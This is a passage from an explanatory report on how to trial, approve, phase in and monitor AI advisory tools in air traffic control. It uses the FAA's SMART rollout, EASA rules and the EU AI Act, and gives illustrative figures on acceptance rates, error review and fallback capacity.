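Operators also change as they use the system. Some stop checking it, others learn to ignore its warnings, and some learn where it fails. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 (19%) dealt with changes from repeated use.

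Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects, shown here for a trial in its eighth week. The figures are illustrative and give the share of conflicts that controllers handle correctly.

| Controllers in week eight | Handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Have never had the adviser | 90% |
| Get it for the first time this week | 95% |
| Have had it from the start and still do | 91% |
| Had it until this week, when researchers took it away | 84% |

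The immediate effect is the gain from first use, here five points (95 − 90). The habituation effect is the change that comes with long use, here a loss of four points (91 − 95). The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of one point over never having the adviser. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have lost the adviser and people who never had it, here a loss of six points (84 − 90). A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect.

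Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four by giving some people the tool throughout, giving some no tool, and having others start or stop using it at different times. A common alternative is to show or hide the algorithm's advice at random for each decision, but this gives biased results if earlier advice changes how people handle later cases. The plan for 24 controllers has the same weakness, so it suits comparisons within a day but cannot replace a longer study.

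The staggered design needs more people for the same precision and has to run for weeks. Taking the adviser away from controllers in live traffic could be dangerous, so the groups that stop using it should make their unaided decisions in a simulator. Freight planning would be easier to start with, because a supervisor can check each plan before a lorry leaves.

The method also assumes that one person's experience with the tool does not affect anyone else's decisions. Controllers break this assumption whenever they tell colleagues what the adviser got wrong, which *Trustworthy AI* found is part of how they learn about their tools. Researchers can assign whole shift teams to each group instead of individuals, but a team that shares its experience then counts as one unit, so a centre with six teams of ten controllers has closer to six independent participants than 60.

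## Approval, phased introduction and monitoring in service

Trials give an operating organisation miss rates and response times from a simulator. Before operators use the system on live traffic, someone has to draw and justify conclusions from those figures about daily work, then check them once the system is in service.

### The safety argument

A safety argument starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A control centre introducing the conflict adviser might claim that wrong advice will cause at most one loss of separation every two years. (The figures here are illustrations.) Its 60 controllers each get about 200 recommendations a week, or roughly 600,000 a year between them:

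losses of separation a year = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones accepted × share that nobody corrects in time

600,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.3

Engineers can estimate the share of wrong advice from recorded traffic and the last factor by simulating what follows a bad turn. The share accepted comes from trials with operators and is the least certain figure, because controllers check more when they know somebody is watching. If they accept half of the wrong advice at work instead of a tenth, the result rises to 1.5 losses of separation a year, three times the limit. The argument should therefore state the 10% as an assumption and include a plan for the centre to measure it in service.

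The argument should also list what each figure depends on, such as the operational domain, the staffing on each shift and the weekly hour of practice without the adviser. A manager who later cuts that hour removes part of the evidence for approval, and the safety department can object on that ground.

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If staff rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should need qualification in proportion to the risk. If an organisation cites human checks as a reason not to qualify a tool, regulators should ask for evidence of those checks, such as the share of planted errors its staff catch, because clicking "accept" doesn't show that anyone verified the output.

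### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software runs on live data while operators work without seeing its output. Engineers can find faults that do not occur in simulation, such as a radar feed that drops out during weekly maintenance. They can also count the recommendations and alerts that operators would receive in a normal shift.

Instructors then judge the recommendations, because one that differs from the controller's solution is not necessarily wrong and one that matches it can still be bad. If they find no serious error in 3,000 recommendations, the centre can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. The software would produce that many in less than two days, but judging them at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

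A two-day shadow period in October misses both summer thunderstorms and snow, so engineers should also replay recorded days from other seasons. During replay, the software must receive only the forecasts that were available at each moment, or hindsight will inflate its results.

Shadow mode cannot show how operators respond to the advice. It also does not show how the software's own plan would have ended, because the controller has already turned one of the aircraft and changed the situation. Engineers have to simulate that outcome.

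### Widening in stages

The first site should have moderate traffic, staff who took part in the trials and a practised way of working without the software. Success there is weak evidence that the software will work at a busier site, so each expansion of its use needs its own conditions. The plan below is an example for the conflict adviser.

| Stage | Continue when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Instructors find no serious error in 3,000 recommendations | The software fails to notice missing or frozen data |
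| One sector in quiet hours, with a coach | Controllers catch planted errors in replays as often as in the trial | Accepted advice leads to a loss of separation |
| The same sector at all hours | Three months pass within the limits, including one drill in which the adviser fails at peak traffic | Staff cannot reduce traffic quickly enough after a failure |
| Other sectors, one at a time | Each new sector stays within the limits for a month | Two sectors exceed the same limit |

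The organisation should write these conditions before the first day of use, because after months of work and a public announcement, managers will tend to explain away bad results. A shift supervisor should be able to stop the system without asking permission, but restarting it should need approval from somebody who is not responsible for the project's schedule.

### SMART, the FAA's tool for traffic managers

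The FAA is introducing a tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). It predicts where congestion will build up and recommends routes and departure times, mostly before aircraft leave the gate. It draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, airline schedules, airport capacity and controller staffing. SMART uses predictive machine learning and not generative AI, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

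SMART's users are traffic managers, who balance the flow of flights across whole regions. Specialists at a 24-hour operations centre review each recommendation before passing it on. Local facility leaders can then accept or decline it, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Because people decide whether to follow its recommendations, SMART would probably be Level 1B on EASA's scale.

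A second review adds little unless the reviewer checks carefully. Suppose each reviewer alone catches 60% of bad recommendations. Together they would catch 84% if their misses were independent. If local managers assume the specialists have already checked, and so catch only 20% of what reaches them, the total falls to 68%.

In June 2026 the FAA awarded a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million to Air Space Intelligence, which makes the Flyways software that Alaska Airlines dispatchers use. The contract also covers Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), a new data system for the agency's national command centre (FAA, *Modern Skies*, 2026). The timeline draws on CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026), MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* and CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, among others.

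| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | An FAA adviser describes a "bounded introduction" for traffic at 24,000 feet and above |
| 22 June | The FAA announces the contract |
| 21 September | Limited use starts around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports, with a 90-day evaluation planned |
| 9 October | House members ask the FAA to pause |
| 13 October | 23 House Democrats ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to investigate |
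| 10 November | The FAA expands SMART to all 22 en-route control centres, on day 50 |
| 13 November | A telecommunications failure stops flights nationwide for nearly five hours |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask for validation data by 30 November |
| 1 December | FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford tells a House subcommittee that validation with airlines is still under way |

#### The objections and the replies

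Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, whose district includes Reagan National, objected to making residents "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. Beyer still backed the October letter and wants controllers' feedback and independently verified testing before deployment.

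That letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), says that some frontline staff heard about the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had no part in the design, testing or implementation and could not judge the effect on its members.

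Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, replied that "the machine never makes a decision" and invited sceptics to look at the software. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* also reports his argument that traffic managers deserve better than 1980s software. Buckendorf is right about the formal division of work, and managers planning flights hours ahead have far more time to refuse a suggestion than a controller facing a conflict. But his reply doesn't address over-reliance, which can occur even when a person clearly has the final say.

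SMART also has less potential for direct harm than some critics suggest. It sends nothing directly into the systems controllers use, and FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes its purpose as reducing delays, not improving safety. It could still affect safety indirectly. For example, if a sector can handle 18 aircraft and already expects 16, rerouting four more into it to avoid a storm would overload it. The controller there would have the extra work without having seen the recommendation, so the union's absence from testing is a gap.

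Timing is the only publicly known link between SMART and the November ground stop. The FAA has ruled out the tool as a contributor, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026).

#### The public evidence

The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and a total saving of 30 hours of flying. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* includes the FAA's example of a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes, well above the average.

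These figures suggest that the tool can shorten some flights. They do not include how many recommendations staff rejected, how many accepted ones turned out badly, or whether the new routes added to controllers' workload. Officials say the FAA tested the system in phases, trained staff and assessed it before the expansion, but the 24 House Democrats said they had received no substantive information proving that the system had been validated. At the December hearing, a member asked Bedford which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned an embedded safety officer and SMART's separation from controllers' systems but named no benchmark.

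Bedford said the agency expanded the test early because aviation companies and others wanted to try the tool on routes outside the capital region. That is a sensible reason to widen it, since most flights to Washington start far away. It does not explain why the agency could not first publish the results of the 50 days, or set new conditions for a much larger stage. In September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace", as Ryan reports in *Duffy* (2026).

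Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find other routes. Engineers could test this by replaying that day with the data available at the time and publishing when the software would have warned planners and how many diversions it would have avoided. They should also replay days when a forecast storm never arrived, because needless reroutes have drawbacks too.

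Outside review is especially important because the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates its safety. *FAA seeks to acquire a stake in air traffic management systems developer* (UA.News, 2026), citing Politico and AeroTime, reports that the agency has also drafted terms for buying shares in Air Space Intelligence. The negotiations may not lead to a purchase, but owning shares would give the FAA a reason to want good results. The GAO, which the lawmakers asked to examine the FAA's risk assessments, performance standards and choice of first site, would be a more independent judge.

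### The rules in the United States

In a 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance, the FAA proposes to approve AI in aviation by working within existing safety rules, starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and needs different assurance. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so a manufacturer cannot use it as a checklist for approval.

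Under the FAA's safety management system, staff identify the hazards of a change to air traffic control, assess the risks and record the result in a signed document. In the October letter, the FAA was asked whether it had completed this document for SMART, and whether an official had made a formal "in-service decision" before operational use began.

The letter also cites a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, which classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, train its users and obtain an independently reviewed impact assessment. The FAA could argue that a planning tool does not control traffic, but the letter asks for the written determination in that case. The FAA could answer much of the criticism by publishing either the assessment or the determination.

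### The European aviation rules

EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, would set general specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale reports that it would require a comprehensive risk assessment before an organisation seeks authorisation, and that EASA will at first limit how safety-critical an AI system's function may be. Systems that advise people are therefore likely to gain approval sooner than systems that act alone.

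The specifications need to be linked to the rules that pilots, airlines and control centres already follow. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for this rulemaking, lists the regulations the agency intends to change, including those on aircrew, controller licensing, air operations and air traffic management. AIN describes NPA 2025-07 as the first part of a two-stage proposal. EASA planned the second part for 2026, but its September summary of recent work lists only the first.

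Until the rules are final, applicants work with existing aviation law and EASA's concept papers. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) states that it is not definitive guidance, but EASA can refer to it in the documents for a particular certification project. An applicant who ignores it may therefore have to meet its objectives later, when changing the design costs more.

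Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan. EASA says it adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic. It also extends the guidance to Level 3 systems. EASA now intends to consolidate the material.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the person overseeing one can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or override the output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend use if it suspects a serious risk, report serious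 incidents, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers before introducing the system at their workplace.

Together, the two articles cover most of the conditions for meaningful control. However, neither specifies how much time the person must have to decide, so a system that allows only ten seconds for a veto could formally comply unless a regulator interprets "effective" oversight as requiring enough time.

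Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in the 2026 amendment to the Act, and the route into transport depends on the type of system.

| System | How the articles apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components used in managing road traffic | Both apply directly | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Safety components of cable cars and pleasure boats | Both apply directly | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
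| Cars, trains and ships' equipment under EU product law | Lawmakers must take Article 14 into account in sector rules | When each sector's rules change |
| Aviation | The same, through Article 108 and EASA's rules | When the EU adopts those rules |

Software that only shortens queues at traffic lights may not count as a safety component, while software that closes a tunnel after a crash probably does.

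Article 108 of the Act refers to Chapter III, Section 2, which contains Article 14, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to that section. Article 26, which lists duties to monitor an adviser, keep logs and give staff authority, is in Section 3, so for airlines those duties will have to come from aviation rules. In the meantime, an airline could adopt the list voluntarily, because doing so costs little compared with the system itself.

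### What to record

EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changing data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, has linked one AI system for detecting other aircraft to continuous safety assessment in service. Both kinds of monitoring require records that allow someone to reconstruct a decision.

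| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Shows whether an update changed the advice |
| Input data, with times and gaps | Allows a replay and reveals stale data |
| Advice, confidence and reasons | Shows whether confidence matched results |
| What the screen displayed | Separates what the software calculated from what the operator could see |
| Operator's response, time taken and any reason | Shows how people use the advice |
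| What happened next | Gives a basis for judging the decision |

### What a 99% acceptance rate means

Suppose two control centres each receive 50,000 recommendations a month and accept 99% of them (an illustration).

| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advice that is right | 99% | 90% |
| Right advice accepted | 100% | 99% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 0% | 99% |
| Overall acceptance | 99% | 99% |
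| Wrong recommendations accepted each month | 0 | 4,950 |

A manager cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone whether controllers are checking the software's advice. The rate may be high because the advice is excellent and controllers are attentive, or because they approve nearly everything. It may fall because the software has become worse or because controllers have become more careful.

Instructors need to replay a sample of the software's recommendations that controllers accepted. They should look at the traffic and choose their own solution before seeing the software's solution, or they may approve it for the same reasons the controller did. Random samples are unbiased but rarely contain an error when errors are rare. Instructors should therefore spend most of their effort on recommendations that a separate program flags as risky, and review a smaller random sample to check what that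 program misses.

### Signs that the data are changing

Software trained on last year's traffic can become less accurate when routes, aircraft or procedures change, even if nobody touches the program. One common check compares the mix of cases now with the mix in the training data:

change index = sum of (share now − share in training) × ln(share now ÷ share in training)

If 70% of flights in the training data entered a sector from the west, 25% from the south and 5% from the north, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%, the index is 0.015 + 0 + 0.110 = 0.125. Analysts often treat values above 0.1 as a reason to investigate and values above 0.25 as a large change. These limits come from credit scoring, so a control centre should set its own using data from past months. The index can miss a new combination of familiar conditions, such as strong wind on a route that used to be calm.

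Other signs include more missing inputs, controllers giving the same reason for many rejections, and confidence that stays high while the share of correct advice falls.

### A monthly review

This review covers the control centre described in the safety argument. The centre expects 50 in 50,000 recommendations to be wrong, and expects controllers to accept five of those 50. All figures are illustrative.

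In one month controllers accept 49,500 recommendations and reject 500. Instructors examine every rejection and find that the advice was wrong in 40 cases. In the other 460, the controller preferred a different safe solution. A separate program projects each accepted recommendation forward and flags 300 in which aircraft might have come too close without a further instruction. Instructors judge 45 of those to be wrong. They find no error in a random sample of 300 from the remaining 49,200.

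| Measure | Expected | Investigate at | Suspend at | This month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 99% | Below 97% or above 99.7% | None | 99% |
| Wrong recommendations found | 50 | 70 | 100 | 85 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Accepted within three seconds | 5% | 10% | 25% | 14% |
| Change index, worst sector | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Unplanned failures | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

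Ten or more accepted errors would occur by chance in about one month in 30, so reaching that limit should trigger an inquiry but not a shutdown. Twenty would almost never occur by chance. With 45 in a month, the centre suspends the recommendations but keeps the conflict warnings, which show no sign of a fault. Under the safety argument, that rate would lead to 2.7 losses of separation a year instead of 0.3.

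The acceptance rate was as expected, but controllers caught at most 40 of 85 wrong recommendations (47%), compared with the 90% in the safety argument. The true figure could be lower, because a random sample of 300 unflagged cases with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to 1%, or nearly 500 more errors a month. A year of such samples without an error would lower that limit to about 40 a month.

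Instructors next look for a pattern in the accepted errors. Of the 45, 31 came from one sector, where a new route had brought more flights from the north. The software predicted that these flights would turn at a point the new route does not use. The centre can remove that sector from the operational domain until engineers have retrained the model. The other sectors still had 14 accepted errors, nearly three times the number expected for the whole centre, and controllers there were also accepting advice very quickly. Those controllers need practice with wrong advice before the recommendations return.

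At two minutes for each rejection and three for each replay, the review takes about 47 hours, more than a quarter of one person's working month. The reviewer should not report to the manager whose savings depend on the adviser. Individual controllers' results should go to their instructors, since staff who fear punishment may start rejecting good advice in order to look careful.

### Falling back to a conventional system

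When the adviser stops, the centre needs an older system that works without it, and less traffic if controllers depended on the advice to handle the load. Suppose a controller manages 18 aircraft with the adviser but only 14 without it, and each aircraft spends 12 minutes in the sector on average. (These figures are also illustrations.) If neighbouring sectors immediately cut the flow by a third, the number of aircraft after t minutes is about

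12 + 6 × e^(−t ÷ 12)

and takes 13 minutes to fall to 14. For those 13 minutes the controller has more traffic than they can safely handle alone. The centre can add a second controller, give the adviser a backup or never let traffic exceed 14. If it does none of these, the extra capacity depends on the adviser never failing at a peak.

Switching back should also be deliberate. Software that repeatedly fails and recovers can confuse staff more than a long outage, so the supervisor might wait until it has run stably for 30 minutes and then switch back during a quiet period.

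For now SMART has a fallback, because FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer beside existing systems. This may change, because MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that FMDS will replace the agency's old Traffic Flow Management System and that SMART operates within FMDS. Once the old system is gone, one fault could remove both SMART and the data that managers need to plan without it. The FAA should test planning without SMART or that data before it retires the old system.

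### After a model update

A new version of the software can make fewer errors overall but fail in situations the old version handled correctly. Suppose it makes 40 errors a month instead of 50, but 25 of the 40 occur in situations where controllers have learned to trust the software because the old version got them right. Engineers should therefore list the cases that became worse as well as the total number of errors, run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one, and repeat the hidden test scenarios. Before the new version appears on their screens, staff practise the cases that changed.

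If engineers retrain the model on service records and treat every accepted recommendation as correct, the 45 errors in the monthly review become training examples for the next model. They should train only on decisions whose results somebody has checked, and keep some traffic records from before the adviser was introduced for comparison. After an update, they should also recalculate the expected values for the monthly limits, because the old values are for the previous software.

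### Records after an accident

After an accident or a near miss, the organisation should immediately lock the records, including a working copy of the software version in use. Investigators can then feed the same data into that copy and check whether it gives the same advice. If they cannot reproduce the advice, they may never learn whether the fault lay in the model, the data or the display.

All the logs need a common clock. Near Reagan National, the controller questioned the helicopter crew six seconds after the conflict alert, so a seven-second clock error could have put the question before the alert in the record. The October letter on SMART asked whether the FAA enters accepted and overridden recommendations in its National Traffic Management Log. Without such entries, an investigator could see that a sector was overloaded but not that flights had been sent there because of a recommendation.

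A log can show that a controller clicked "accept" after two seconds, but investigators also need interviews, radio recordings and the screen display to find out what the controller had understood and who else was calling. The monthly reviews show whether colleagues had been accepting the same kind of error for months, which an accident file does not.
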